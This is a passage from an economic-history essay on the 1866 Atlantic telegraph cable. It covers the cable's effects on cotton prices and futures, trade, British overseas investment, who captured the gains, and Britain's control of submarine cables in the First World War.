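Cotton futures are a clearer case of a complementary change. A futures contract is an agreement to sell a standard amount at a fixed price on a later date. It lets a merchant whose cotton is at sea pass the risk of a fall in price to someone else.

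Suppose a merchant buys 10,000 pounds of cotton in New York at 12 pence a pound, pays a penny a pound to ship it, and on the same day telegraphs an agent to sell the same amount in Liverpool for delivery next month at 13.5 pence. He will make half a penny a pound, or about £21. If the price drops to 12 pence while the ship is at sea, he still makes £21, whereas without the contract he would have lost about £42. If it climbs to 15 pence, he makes £21 instead of about £83. This hedge would have worked much less well before the cable, because the order would have taken ten days to reach Liverpool and the price might have moved by then. *Buying time* (Engel, 2015) explains that merchants had always wanted faster trade, but information could not travel much faster than goods until the nineteenth century.

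According to Steinwender, historians usually date the first transatlantic futures trading in cotton to 1868 or 1869, two to three years after the cable. This trading did not fully take off until exchanges organised it in the 1870s. The magazine Financial History (2018) dates the first cotton futures on the New York Cotton Exchange to around 1870 and those in New Orleans to around 1882, about four and sixteen years after the cable.

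The Chicago Board of Trade introduced futures in May 1865, fourteen months before the Atlantic cable opened. The Board allowed only members to trade, set the trading hours, standardised how contracts were settled and made traders deposit money against possible losses. Cotton exchanges needed similar rules before a merchant could trust a contract with a stranger. The cable made futures more useful for cotton that crossed the ocean, but the cotton trade still had to set up the exchanges and rules.

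### Directing ships by telegram

The telegraph could also help tramp steamers, which sail wherever they can find cargo. Owners could learn by telegraph which port had grain waiting and send a ship there, so that it spent less time idle in harbour or crossing the sea half empty. Byron Lew and Bruce Cater argued in 2006 that the telegraph lowered transport costs in this way and so increased world trade between 1870 and 1910.

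If they are right, the telegraph caused some of the fall in freight rates that economists contrast with its effects. But Steinwender points out that their data begin after 1870, at least four years after the Atlantic cable, so they cannot compare shipping before and after the cable or measure how long owners took to reorganise. Their explanation also depends on how many ports were on the network, and submarine cables did not reach Australia until 1872 or the east coast of South America until 1874.

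Cotterlaz and Fize (2021), in *Information in the First Globalization*, criticise how Lew and Cater measured the telegraph. For each pair of countries, Lew and Cater multiplied the total number of telegrams sent by one by the total sent by the other, but two countries that both sent many telegrams might not have been connected to each other. Countries that trade a lot also have more reason to send telegrams, so a large estimated effect could partly reflect trade increasing telegraph use.

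### Trade between connected countries

Cotterlaz and Fize instead recorded when each pair of countries gained a telegraph connection, directly or through other countries, between 1850 and 1914. They used a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from how much each tends to export and import and from barriers such as distance. They controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year and for anything permanent about a pair. This makes their estimate a difference-in-differences comparison between pairs, like the one for Chinese prefectures.

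Trade between two countries rose by about 40 per cent after a telegraph connected them, and by a further 30 per cent if an international news agency also covered both. News agencies had no significant effect without a telegraph connection. Havas in France, Reuters in Britain and Wolff in Germany divided Europe between them in 1859 and agreed to share their news. They extended the agreement to further countries in 1867, 1876, 1889 and 1902. Telegrams were expensive and private, but any small exporter could read agency reports for the price of a newspaper.

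This is another case of delayed complementary change. The news agencies added Australia and South America to their agreement in 1876, four years after Australia got its cable and two years after South America did. The effect on trade kept growing for up to thirty years after a connection, which Cotterlaz and Fize attribute to merchants building business relationships abroad. A thirty-year rise is also harder to credit to the telegraph than an immediate one, because a pair of countries may meanwhile exchange migrants, lend each other money or sign treaties, and the equation does not control for changes specific to the pair.

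Governments and companies may have built cables where they already expected trade to grow. Cotterlaz and Fize tried to reduce this bias by looking at pairs of countries that became connected by accident, such as Chile and Egypt, which the 1874 line joined through other countries, and at pairs whose news coverage was a by-product of a larger deal. The combination of telegraph and news agency still raised trade significantly in those pairs. They also found that trade became more volatile after a connection, as Steinwender did for cotton.

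In the most recent study, *Information costs and trade*, Bottomley and Varian (2024) are much more sceptical. They assembled what they believe is the most complete list of when telegraph links opened and compared it with British exports to each destination from 1849 to 1890. They found no statistically significant effect outside the British Empire, and they consider the earlier estimates implausibly high. *Oxford Economic Papers* published the study in July 2026.

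The two results do not directly contradict each other. Britain is only one exporter, and if the effect takes thirty years to build, a study that ends in 1890 would miss much of it for links that opened in the 1870s. But Britain was at the centre of the cable network, so it is surprising that the study did not detect a 40 per cent effect there. Other forces certainly had large effects on trade. From 1870 to 1913 world trade grew by 400 per cent while freight rates fell by half, and *Global Trade and the Maritime Transport Revolution* attributes the boom mainly to growing incomes and finds no evidence that shipping was the primary driver. This makes the telegraph's contribution hard to isolate, and the 40 per cent is better read as an upper estimate.

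### British money abroad

The telegraph seems to have had a larger effect on British investment overseas. Wache (2023), in *Information Flows and Global Capital Allocation*, added up the money that borrowers in 33 countries raised each year on the London Stock Exchange between 1865 and 1914. Fifteen of those countries already had a telegraph link with Britain in 1865, so his estimates depend on the 18 that gained one later, from the United States and Canada in 1866 to Thailand in 1883.

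Total flows to a country began to rise in the first year of its link and levelled off after about five years, or around 1879 for a country that got its cable in 1874. Wache describes the new level as about twice that of the year before the link. But his model uses an exponential scale, on which his estimates of 1 to 1.5 mean flows 2.7 to 4.5 times as large. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

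Funding for private borrowers, such as railway and mining companies, had already been rising for about five years when the cable arrived. Companies may have laid cables to places that were attracting investors anyway. Wache suggests other explanations, including that investors expected the cable and that partial links had already helped. For example, Britain's connection to India in 1864 probably helped news from Australia reach London faster, eight years before Australia had its own cable.

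To isolate the effect of the cables, he used the ruggedness of the seabed. A rough seabed delays a cable by making it harder to lay, but it should have little to do with how much London's investors want to lend to the country at the other end. He estimates that a new cable raised flows to private recipients by 100 to 200 per cent, and flows to governments by less. In comparable regressions, adopting the gold standard, which investors took as a sign of sound money, went with a rise of about 40 per cent.

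Railways and public utilities gained about as much as industries that had more use for international telegrams. British newspapers mentioned countries more often once those countries were on the network, and the estimated effect shrank substantially when Wache accounted for the number of articles. He concludes that the cable worked partly by informing investors. Some borrowers understood this at the time. The government of New South Wales paid more than £1,300 each time it telegraphed its treasurer's financial statement to London.

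Wache's estimates provide little evidence about the Atlantic cable, because his data begin in 1865 and include only one year before the United States was connected, the year the Civil War ended. The estimates mainly cover Latin America, East Asia, Australasia and South Africa.

### How long each gain took

Times in the table run from the 1866 cable, except those for trade and capital, which run from when each country or pair of countries gained its own connection.

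| Outcome | Time from cable to measurable effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Securities prices | Almost at once | Moderate: few securities, and a financial panic nearby |
| Cotton prices | Probably weeks | Strong that the gap narrowed, weaker on how much |
| Cotton futures | 2–3 years for the first contracts, 4 or more for organised trading | Good on dates, moderate on the cable as cause |
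| Wheat prices | About 9 years | Weak: a gap in the data of at least 15 years |
| Use of cargo ships | Unknown, as the data begin at least 4 years later | Weak |
| British capital exports | About 5 years to reach full effect | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
| Trade between two countries | Grows for up to 30 years | Disputed |

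## Who captured the gains from the cable

Faster news narrowed the cotton price gap within a year, but the narrower gap does not show who profited. The cable's owner seemed best placed to do so, because until 1869 every transatlantic telegram had to pass over its lines.

### What the company charged and earned

Investors set up the Anglo-American Telegraph Company in March 1866 to pay for that summer's expedition. It charged £20 for a message of up to twenty words and £1 for each further word. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”* reprints an August 1866 complaint by the magazine's editors. They had paid £24, or $120 in gold, for a twenty-word message to London because the company also charged for the date. A message cost about ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman, according to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*.

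| Date | Minimum charge | Price per word |
|---|---|---|
| July 1866 | £20 for 20 words | 20 shillings (£1) |
| Late 1866 | £10 for 20 words | 10 shillings |
| 1867 | £5 for 10 words | 10 shillings |
| 1869 | £2 for 10 words | 4 shillings |
| 1872 | None | 4 shillings |
| 1883 | None | 2 shillings |
| 1887 | None | 6 pence (half a shilling) |
| 1889 | None | 1 shilling |

Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* traces most of this fall. It gives a price of £10 for ten words in late 1866, which would have left the price per word unchanged. The table instead uses the figure given by the chairman of the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, who told its first general meeting in February 1867 that the tariff had come down from 20 shillings a word to 10.

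The company started cutting prices before it had a rival. During three months of 1867 the cable carried 2,772 commercial messages, about 30 a day, and used only 5 per cent of its capacity. Revenue averaged $2,500 a day. The company then halved the price of a telegram and revenue rose to $2,800 a day, so traffic must have more than doubled. The chairman had described a similar response to the first price cut, with extra business making up for the lower price within a month or six weeks.

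Once a cable is on the seabed, another telegram costs its owner almost nothing, so the most profitable tariff is roughly the one that brings in the most revenue. Halving the price twice had barely changed revenue, which suggests that the company was already near its most profitable tariff and that charging more would have earned it little extra. The evidence is less clear because the land lines across Newfoundland sometimes stayed down for days in bad weather, and the chairman thought there was no point in seeking more business until they improved.

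Profits were still high. The directors' report, reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper as *Anglo-American Telegraph Company (Limited)*, gave net earnings of £81,880 for the first five months on a capital of £600,000, or about 33 per cent a year. Shareholders received a first dividend of 10 per cent, and by February 1867 stock that had cost them £100 was selling for £150.

Part of this return paid them for a risk few others would take. People connected with the cable's manufacturer had put up the first £230,000. The company then raised very little at meetings in London, Manchester, Liverpool and Glasgow. Most of the rest came through the bankers J. S. Morgan & Co., largely from the same circle, a few weeks before the panic of May 1866. The chairman believed they would have raised nothing after the panic.

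The Anglo-American also had to share its earnings with the older Atlantic Telegraph Company, whose investors had paid for the earlier failures. The Anglo-American kept the first £125,000 of each year's cable earnings and received £25,000 from the company that ran the Newfoundland lines, for a total return of 25 per cent on its capital. The next £72,000 of cable earnings went to the older company, and the two split anything above that equally. At the pace of the first five months, the cable would have earned about £196,500 a year, and the older company would have received £71,500 of that.

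Land telegraph companies took another share. In 1867 a ten-word message from London to Austin, Texas, cost £6 12s. 4d., according to Müller and Tworek's *The telegraph and the bank*. The Atlantic crossing accounted for £5 of that, and the rest, about a quarter, went to land lines and taxes. Western Union had at least 90 per cent of the land telegraph market in every American state until 1900. Its average price fell from $1.09 to 30 cents a message over that period, Fessenden writes, but it still kept 30 to 40 per cent of its revenue as profit.

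Customers cut their cable bills by using codes. In one codebook the word "ELGIN" meant that every article shipped to the buyer was of good quality, and "unholy" could stand for any of 160 words or ideas. A merchant who replaced ten words with one cut his bill by nine-tenths, apart from any minimum charge. The cable companies complained that this deprived them of profits they had expected. Müller writes that during the 1870s and 1880s both sides turned to the International Telegraph Union, which set common rules for national telegraph services, to settle what counted as a word.

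### Rivals and the pool

Such profits attract competitors. The Anglo-American's partners had a fifty-year monopoly on landing cables in Newfoundland, granted by the colony's government in 1854, but it did not stop anyone from landing a cable elsewhere in North America. The chairman admitted this to shareholders and told them the safest policy was to work so well and cheaply that there would be no room for others.

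The first rival came in 1869 with a cable from Brest to the French island of St Pierre, near Newfoundland. Julius Reuter, founder of the news agency, had helped launch the company behind it because he wanted cheaper rates for his news. Soon after the line opened, the company had to accept a working agreement with the Anglo-American, which absorbed it in 1873.

The agreement grew into what people called the pool, or joint purse, in which companies combined their receipts and divided them in fixed proportions. If a company entitled to 23 per cent took £100 of business from its partner, the total would stay the same, and so would the company's income. If it cut its price to win that business, the total would fall and both companies would receive less.

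Those proportions come from a real contest. The Direct United States Cable Company opened its line in 1875, and by early 1877 it was carrying 23 per cent of the traffic against the Anglo-American's 77, according to the Thames Star's *Report of the Anglo-American Telegraph Company*. The Anglo-American blamed competition for a fall of £22,856 in its half-yearly traffic. Later that year the Direct company joined the pool. The American financier Jay Gould laid cables in 1881 and 1882, and his company joined the pool in 1883.

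John William Mackay and James Gordon Bennett, the owner of the *New York Herald*, founded the Commercial Cable Company in 1884. The Science Museum Group's *Commercial Cable Company* describes their aim as breaking Gould's monopoly of transatlantic messages, though Gould was strictly one member of a pool. The new company stayed outside the pool and laid two cables at once, so that a single break would not put it out of business. In the price war that followed, the tariff fell to sixpence a word. It went back up to a shilling in 1888 and stayed there until shortly after the First World War. In 1903 every Atlantic company was charging that price, including those outside the pool.

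The companies therefore held the price up at a shilling, double the lowest rate of the price war but only a twentieth of the opening tariff. In 1903 the oldest Atlantic company took in about as much as it had 25 years earlier, because the lower price cancelled out a large increase in messages.

Dividends fell as well. In a letter to the British government in December 1896, the Anglo-American Telegraph Company's manager listed its payments since 1881, which averaged £2 7s. per £100 of stock. In 1886, when the price war brought the rate down to sixpence, shareholders received 5 shillings per £100. The manager blamed "unreasonable competition" and too many cable companies. He was arguing against a low tariff on a proposed Pacific cable, so he had a reason to make the business look unprofitable.

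Later dividend rates also understate the large gains that the original investors could make. The half-yearly dividends reported in early 1877 came to about £140,000, equal to 23 per cent of the £600,000 with which the Anglo-American began. By then its stock was much larger, because it had taken over other companies and laid new cables. Under the 1866 agreement, the Atlantic company could buy out the Anglo-American's investors only by paying £200 for every £100 of stock.

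The owners kept more control on other routes. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, find that competition grew after the 1880s on the North Atlantic, the busiest route, while the British group Eastern and Associated dominated elsewhere until the 1920s. It had total control of the route from Britain through India to Australasia.

### Cotton merchants

Whether the merchants who read the telegrams could keep the gain depended on how hard they had to compete. Steinwender measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.05 for twenty equal firms. Using records of individual shipments, she found an index of about 0.05 for cotton merchants both before and after the cable. The same was true of merchants who imported from Egypt and the East Indies, whose news did not come by the Atlantic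 cable.

An index of about 0.05 could also describe a market in which one merchant had 20 per cent of the trade and eighty rivals had 1 per cent each. But rivals who could see the same Liverpool price would bid against him for cotton in New York whenever the expected profit was unusually high. The gain therefore probably passed through the merchants to the people who sold them cotton and the mills that bought it. This is an inference from the market's structure, since Steinwender did not observe profits.

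Her averages give it some support. Multiplying the price gap after transport costs by the amount shipped gives a rough figure for what merchants earned before their other expenses. It was about £350,000 in the year before the cable and at least a quarter less in the year after, although they shipped 37 per cent more cotton. The calculation uses prices on the same day instead of the price when the cotton landed, and it gives busy and quiet days equal weight, so only the direction of the change is of much use. Merchants also took less risk to earn the smaller sum. Steinwender quotes Hammond, who wrote in 1897 that the telegraph had replaced the importer's "blind speculation" with something close to certainty.

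New firms could also have pushed out old ones without changing the index. According to Müller and Tworek, the telegraph expert Charles Bright observed around 1900 that middlemen had become almost obsolete in some branches of international trade, because merchants could now deal directly with distant markets and ships. In the United States, faster news of prices eliminated some of the middlemen who had profited from price differences between cities. The New York Cotton Exchange later reduced the role of local agents who charged growers a commission.

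This is evidence that a kind of work declined. It does not show that particular Liverpool or New York houses failed because of the cable, and some of the decline came from railways and organised exchanges. Futures trading also created work for new brokers, so some middlemen may have changed what they did.

### Growers and mills

If merchants passed the gain on, how the two sides of the Atlantic split it depended on how strongly prices on each side responded to quantities. Suppose fresher news narrows the price gap between New York and Liverpool by one penny. Merchants ship more cotton, which raises the New York price and lowers the Liverpool price. The side whose price moves more gains more.

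By Steinwender's daily estimates, an extra thousand bales raised New York's price by about 1.8 pence and lowered Liverpool's by about 0.05. That would give New York's sellers about 97 per cent of the penny. But the sellers on any given day are whoever already holds cotton in New York, and they can't produce more by the next day. Over a year, farmers can plant more and mills can use less. Steinwender cites yearly estimates that a 1 per cent change in price changes the quantity supplied by 1 to 2 per cent and the quantity demanded by 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. Those would give sellers about 46 to 70 per cent of the penny.

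Her own rough estimate that the United States received 75 per cent of the gain is slightly above that range. Farmers may not have received that gain. The sellers in New York included dealers and speculators, and by then sharecroppers, who worked somebody else's land for a share of the crop, grew much of the South's cotton. A landlord, a local storekeeper or a New York dealer could each have kept part of a higher price before it reached the farmers.

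### The gain from cotton and the company's receipts

The cable's owner earned money from cotton, securities, news and government messages. Dividing its total receipts by the gain from cotton alone gives an upper limit on the share of that gain it could have kept.

Steinwender uses prices and shipments between New York and Liverpool to estimate a saving of £728,000 a year. Her 8 per cent must refer to a wider trade, because her daily averages imply that New York sent Liverpool only about £3.7 million of cotton in the year after the cable, and £728,000 is 20 per cent of that. So it makes sense also to apply the 8 per cent to all American cotton bound for Britain. Production was about two million bales. If Britain took 70 per cent of it, as Fessenden says it did in 1860, it imported 1.4 million bales of 400 pounds. At 11.51 pence a pound they were worth about £27 million, and 8 per cent of that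 is about £2.1 million.

The company's net earnings imply about £196,500 for the first full year. PBS's figure of $2,500 a day implies about £182,500 for 1867 at five dollars to the pound. The figure after the price cut implies about £204,000, so £200,000 is a reasonable round estimate.

| | New York to Liverpool only | All American cotton sent to Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from faster news | £728,000 | £2.1 million |
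| Cable receipts from all traffic | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Most the owner could have kept | 27% | 9% |

The true shares were lower, because cotton merchants did not send every telegram. If they sent half, the shares would be about 14 and 5 per cent. But if the gain was 4 per cent, the bottom of Steinwender's range, rather than 8, the upper limits would double to about 55 and 19 per cent. Even then, close to half of the gain from one commodity on one route went to someone other than the cable's owner, although the owner had no competitors that year.

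The company kept so little of the gain because a price is easy to share. At the opening tariff, sending one twenty-word report of Liverpool prices every working day would have cost about £6,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the smaller estimate of the gain. The cotton exchanges then showed the news to every merchant in the room for free, and the company had no way to charge each person who acted on it. Merchants also sent their own orders, but by Müller and Tworek's account only about ninety firms were exchanging telegrams across the Atlantic in the first decades.

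Lower prices might have attracted far more customers. Henniker Heaton, a British member of parliament who campaigned for a rate of a penny a word, complained that 99 per cent of people could not afford to use the cables. James Anderson, who managed the Eastern group, believed low prices would not pay because people separated by great distances had little wish to write to each other often. Nobody tested the penny rate. The 1867 price cut raised revenue slightly, but we can't infer from it what would have happened at a price ordinary families could afford.

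### News agencies

The cable company sold transmission, and the news agencies sold the news sent over the cable. The exchange newsrooms displayed Reuter's Telegram, a news summary that included cotton prices. An agency could sell the same report to a newspaper, a bank and a broker, and each extra customer cost it very little.

Sharing the cost of a report among subscribers favours large news agencies. If a report costs £10 to collect and send, an agency with fifty subscribers needs 4 shillings from each to cover it, while a newcomer with five needs £2 from each. Before the Atlantic cable, Reuter had also tried to get news first by building a telegraph line across Ireland, which gave him American news about eight hours before his competitors.

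In 1870 Reuters, Havas and Wolff turned their earlier agreement to share news into a formal worldwide cartel. Nalbach, in *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance*, writes that they and the Associated Press of New York gained near-monopolies on supplying telegraphic news to almost all newspapers in their home countries, as well as in overseas empires and on whole continents such as South America. Rivals found it hard to match their low rates, speed and coverage.

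The arrangement lasted far longer than the first Atlantic monopoly. Its profitability is harder to judge, because the agencies also had to pay for correspondents and telegrams. Reuter's attempt to get cheaper rates by owning part of a cable ended in the agreement with the Anglo-American. The clearest beneficiaries were readers who could never have afforded a telegram. In 1870 the *New York Tribune* spent $5,000 to bring over a single report on the Franco-Prussian War, a cost it could spread over all its readers.

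### Being connected and being first

A cotton merchant could profit from yesterday's Liverpool price even if every other merchant had it, because he could use it to decide how much to ship. When brokers trade on price differences, much of the profit goes to the first to act. If ten brokers learn at the same moment that a bond is $10 cheaper in New York than in London, they bid against one another until little profit remains. If one of them learns ten minutes earlier, he can take most of the $10. After the cable cut every broker's delay from ten days to one, a lead of minutes decided who profited.

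The British government took over the inland telegraphs in 1870 and put the Post Office in charge. To raise money that would keep telegrams cheap for the public, the Post Office gave stock exchanges their own telegraph offices and preferred access to the wires. In the 1880s it connected the London Stock Exchange's trading floor directly to the exchanges in Liverpool, Manchester, Glasgow, Leeds and Dublin.

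Business mostly flowed to London, which had more buyers and sellers and so could usually offer a better price. A Liverpool broker who could sell a railway share for £99 at home or £99 10s. in London would telegraph the order to London. That would leave fewer orders in Liverpool, making prices there worse and giving the next broker even more reason to use the telegraph. One manager of the Liverpool Stock Exchange estimated that his city sent London twenty times as much business as London sent back. He may have exaggerated because his exchange was losing business, but other smaller exchanges had the same worry.

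In the late 1880s several provincial exchanges planned direct wires to one another so that they could trade without London. The London exchange and some of the larger provincial ones opposed the plan. Dublin, which had already lost business to the telegraph, feared that any further link would take away more. To protect its revenue from London, the Post Office decided to end direct connections between provincial offices that had no wire to the London exchange. Birmingham, Sheffield, Bradford and others then had to compete for a line to London, which was taking their trade.

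Investors in those towns probably gained, since they could now sell at London's price. The losers were local brokers and the exchanges that had once been the only market for a local company's shares. London's brokers also kept their gains longer than the cable's owner kept its monopoly. A competitor could lay a second cable in three years, but a rival exchange would have needed both the wires and the crowd of traders that made London's prices good.

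London had less influence over wires that ended abroad, partly because they depended on foreign governments. In 1889 its stock exchange threatened to raise the rent on the Post Office's telegraph room from £250 to £500 a year, but offered the room for free if the Post Office would connect the trading floor directly to Paris, Amsterdam, Brussels, Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg. The Post Office agreed but struggled to provide the lines. Paris had eleven wires to London, and reserving some for brokers would have left fewer for everyone else at busy times. Hamburg sent and received no more than about sixty stock exchange messages a day, too few to justify its own wire.

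Brokers elsewhere went around the delays. Those in Milan and Rome often sent their orders to Berlin first, and tried London only if a profit remained. In Liverpool, the direct wires to Le Havre and Hamburg were too crowded to be of much use, and a message relayed through London gave London's brokers a head start. After a German cable connected New York with Emden in 1900, Liverpool's brokers began sending messages for the Continent to New York and back across the ocean. The Atlantic lines were nearly empty during the European morning, so two crossings took less time than waiting for a wire under the North Sea.

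## Whether control of the cables gave Britain a decisive advantage

The cable's owners kept only a small part of what faster news was worth, but a government can use a cable network to read other countries' messages and to cut off an enemy in wartime. Britain was in the best position to do both, because British companies ran most of the world's submarine cables by the end of the nineteenth century. If a lead in communications can grow into what Bostrom called complete world domination, Britain was the country most likely to achieve it.

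### How much of the network was British

Jorma Ahvenainen estimates that about 80 per cent of all submarine cables were British or British-owned until the First World War. By another count, British companies owned two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892. The figures probably differ because many lines had foreign names but British owners. For example, London financiers controlled the nominally French company that laid the 1869 cable from Brest. In 1921 the American government learned that foreigners owned 75 per cent of the company behind the American Pacific cable, including 50 per cent held by the British Eastern group.

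Many governments owned cables, but mostly short ones. Figures from about 1891 in History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications list 798 government cables with an average length of about 16 nautical miles. The 247 private cables averaged about 435 miles and made up 90 per cent of the total length, and nearly all of them were British. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships. A country without such a ship could not repair its own deep-water cables.

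Geography helped, since Britain ruled both Ireland and Newfoundland, the ends of the shortest Atlantic crossing. The empire supplied customers, including colonial governments and settlers who wanted news from home, and brokers on the London Stock Exchange were among the heaviest users of the new cables. The empire also supplied cheap gutta-percha, the tree gum from Southeast Asia that insulated the wire. When the government bought out the inland telegraph companies, their investors had money to put into submarine lines.

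Britain's experience with cables then made its lead harder to close. A pulse of current sent through a long submarine cable arrives late and smeared, and the effect grows with the square of the length, so doubling a cable makes it four times worse. Overhead telegraph lines have little of this problem. Hunt, in *To Rule the Waves*, argues that British engineers and physicists had to understand it because they had the cables, while Germans, French and Americans rarely met it. Other countries often had to import their cables and hire British technicians to lay them. As late as 1931, a single London firm made the great majority of the world's submarine cable.

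For the first few decades the companies laid cables where there were customers, whether or not that suited the empire. The head of the Eastern group refused to lay cables to places with "not even a sandbank on which to catch fish". But the government attached conditions to its permission for cables. An American article of the period, *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, quotes terms that gave official messages priority, barred foreign staff, and let the government occupy every station on British territory in wartime.

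British officials also worried that an enemy could interrupt lines that crossed foreign soil. Governments therefore paid for a Pacific cable from Canada to Australia and New Zealand. It opened in 1902, 36 years after the Atlantic cable, and completed the All-Red Route, a circuit of the globe that touched only British territory. By 1911 the network had so many spare routes that an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa, according to Futility Closet's *Small World* (2016).

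Müller and Tworek call the Pacific cable an economic failure because traffic never came close to covering its construction cost. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, written soon after the First World War, gives a more favorable account. Traffic rose from about 200,000 words in the first year to about 9.5 million a year during the war, and the line was making a gross profit by 1920. On either account, no private company would have built it in 1902.

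### Thirty-four years to a German line

Germany and France resented having to send messages over British cables, and in the 1890s they began to lay more of their own. In 1900, 34 years after the first lasting Atlantic cable, a German cable connected Emden with New York by way of the Azores. A second followed on the same route, and in 1913 the two carried 826,000 messages, or about 2,260 a day. All the Atlantic cables together had carried about 10,000 a day at the start of the century, so by 1913 the German lines had a substantial share of the traffic.

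German firms also laid cables in the East Indies with Dutch partners and across the South Atlantic with French ones. In the last years before 1914, Germany built wireless stations in its African and Pacific colonies, which could reach Berlin without any cable. James Scrymser, an American businessman, had started earlier, building a network down the west coast of Latin America from the 1880s to compete with the British lines there.

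Britain even lost commercial control of the Atlantic route, where it had started. In 1912, 46 years after the Great Eastern reached Newfoundland, Western Union began running all the formerly British Atlantic cables under a business deal. The All-Red Route now depended on an American company for its first ocean crossing.

Britain's lead was shrinking slowly in peacetime. But Germany's new independence from British cables had a weakness, because its Atlantic cables ran through the English Channel.

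### August 1914

In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, approved a scheme to cut Germany's main international cables (Boyd, *The security of subsea cables*). According to the Naval Submarine League, the Post Office and the Royal Navy chose five cables in the Channel to cut, and the Eastern group agreed to store spare cable and station repair ships around the empire.

Britain declared war on 4 August 1914, and the next day the cable ship Alert cut the German lines (Ashdown 2021, *CS Alert*). Germany lost its direct telegraph connection with the United States within four hours of the declaration, according to Britannica. Other ships cut the cables between Liberia and Brazil. By the end of the war the Allies had captured 20,000 nautical miles of German cable. The Post Office diverted one of the two German lines from Emden into Halifax, Nova Scotia, and from July 1917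 used it to link Britain with the Pacific cable. This gave campaigners the state-run Atlantic cable they had wanted for years.

This was a quick and nearly complete success, but it did not silence Germany. A wireless station at Nauen, outside Berlin, sent news to North America at least twice a day. Tworek writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that about 2,000 American newspapers were receiving the German service by October 1916, though the service did little to change opinion in neutral countries.

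The colonial wireless stations worried Britain more, because they could direct German cruisers against merchant ships, and Britain imported more than three-quarters of its cereals and all of its sugar. Cutting cables did not stop wireless, so the stations had to be captured. Pattee (2010), in *A Great and Urgent Imperial Service*, argues that this was a main purpose of campaigns that many historians dismiss as sideshows. On 6 August the Colonial Secretary began asking the dominions to attack nearby German ports and wireless stations. Australia went to New Britain and Nauru, New Zealand to Samoa, and South Africa to German Southwest Africa. Japan occupied the German islands north of the equator and kept them. The last stations in southwest Africa held out until early 1915.

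Germany attacked British cables as well. Its raiders cut the Pacific line at Fanning Island and landed a party on the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the Germans cut a dummy cable that the station's staff had prepared. The station also sent an alarm that led to the destruction of the raiding ship. From 1915 Germany went after the cables across the North Sea, but the British navy controlled those waters well enough for repair ships to work. Boyd writes that Germany at first left the Allied Atlantic cables alone because it needed them too. In 1918, with the United States in the war, German submarines tried to sever them all. They cut many, but never enough at once to isolate Britain.

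The Museum of the History of Science credits the spare routes and naval superiority with keeping the All-Red Route essentially uninterrupted. But merchants faced long delays because military and government messages crowded the lines. A telegram on the busiest routes could take several days, sometimes weeks, which for some traders was as slow as the steamships before 1866. The authorities also banned most private codes. One firm that had spent about £40 a week on coded telegrams would have had to pay about £320 to send them in plain English.

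### Reading other people's telegrams

After losing its own cables, Germany had to rely on other countries'. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico recover territory it had lost to the Americans. His ministry gave the coded message to American diplomats, who were letting Germany use their line, and they sent it to Washington through Copenhagen and London. It reached the German embassy there on 19 January, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram*, and the embassy forwarded it to Mexico.

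In 1917, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram while it was in transit. American newspapers printed it on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April. The interception came more than fifty years after the 1866 Atlantic cable.

Control of the cables was only part of what made this possible. GCHQ's *The birth of Signals Intelligence* explains that Britain had no organisation for reading intercepted messages before 1914. One naval officer tried and failed to break German naval codes between 1910 and 1912, which confirmed his seniors' belief that nobody ever would. The first successes came after France shared years of work on German codes and the Russian navy sent London a codebook from a captured cruiser. Britain also did not need to own the line, because the telegram travelled over American cables that passed through British territory, where Britain could copy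 it.

The Zimmermann telegram also had less effect than its fame suggests. Ehrman (2013) reviews *The Zimmermann Telegram* by the historian Thomas Boghardt, who found that the uproar was short and changed few minds. Germany's decision to let submarines sink ships without restriction was the issue that mattered in March 1917, and it was why President Wilson asked for war. If Boghardt is right, intercepting the telegram, the best-known benefit of Britain's control of the cables, did little to bring the United States into the war, though it usually gets the credit.

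The interceptions still had value. Britain went on reading American diplomatic traffic until the Second World War, and the Americans did not find out until the 1930s. Britannica makes a larger claim for the cables themselves, that without them it would have taken months to arrange the dispatch of troops from the dominions. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how the war would have gone without cables.

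### Radio and the American reply

Britain's use of its position gave other countries a reason to stop depending on British cables. In 1920 the United States refused to let a Western Union cable land in Florida because it would have connected with a British company's system in Brazil and might have strengthened that company's monopoly. In April 1921 the Senate passed a bill to let the President grant or refuse permission for any cable landing. By then British companies owned about 130,000 of the world's 298,000 nautical miles of cable, or 44 per cent, and American companies owned 71,000.

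Shortwave radio did more damage to Britain's advantage. From the late 1920s, about sixty years after the Atlantic cable opened, it carried text and speech between continents without a cable, a landing permit or a repair ship, so a country could talk to the rest of the world without Britain's permission. Together with the Depression, it almost bankrupted the cable companies. Engelsberg Ideas' *Undersea cables and the vulnerability of American power* describes how Britain then kept unprofitable cables because officials wanted a secure alternative to radio. Cutting cables still had some use. In September 1939 Britain again cut the cables from Emden, and Germany had to rely more on radio, which anyone with a receiver could intercept.

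### Measured against world domination

Historians have given reasons both to rate the advantage highly and to limit it. Paul Kennedy's 1971 article on cables and imperial strategy stresses that officials spent decades planning, removing foreign links from Britain's network and preparing to cut the enemy's. Both efforts worked in 1914. Headrick argues in *The Invisible Weapon* (1992) that telecommunication gives people "options, not orders". Cables served peaceful purposes in quiet years and became weapons when governments were already in conflict.

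These views are mostly compatible. Britain had a real advantage that lasted about half a century. But it couldn't use the most valuable part, the power to cut cables and intercept messages, without a war or a serious quarrel with neutral countries, and it needed a navy to protect its own lines while it did so.

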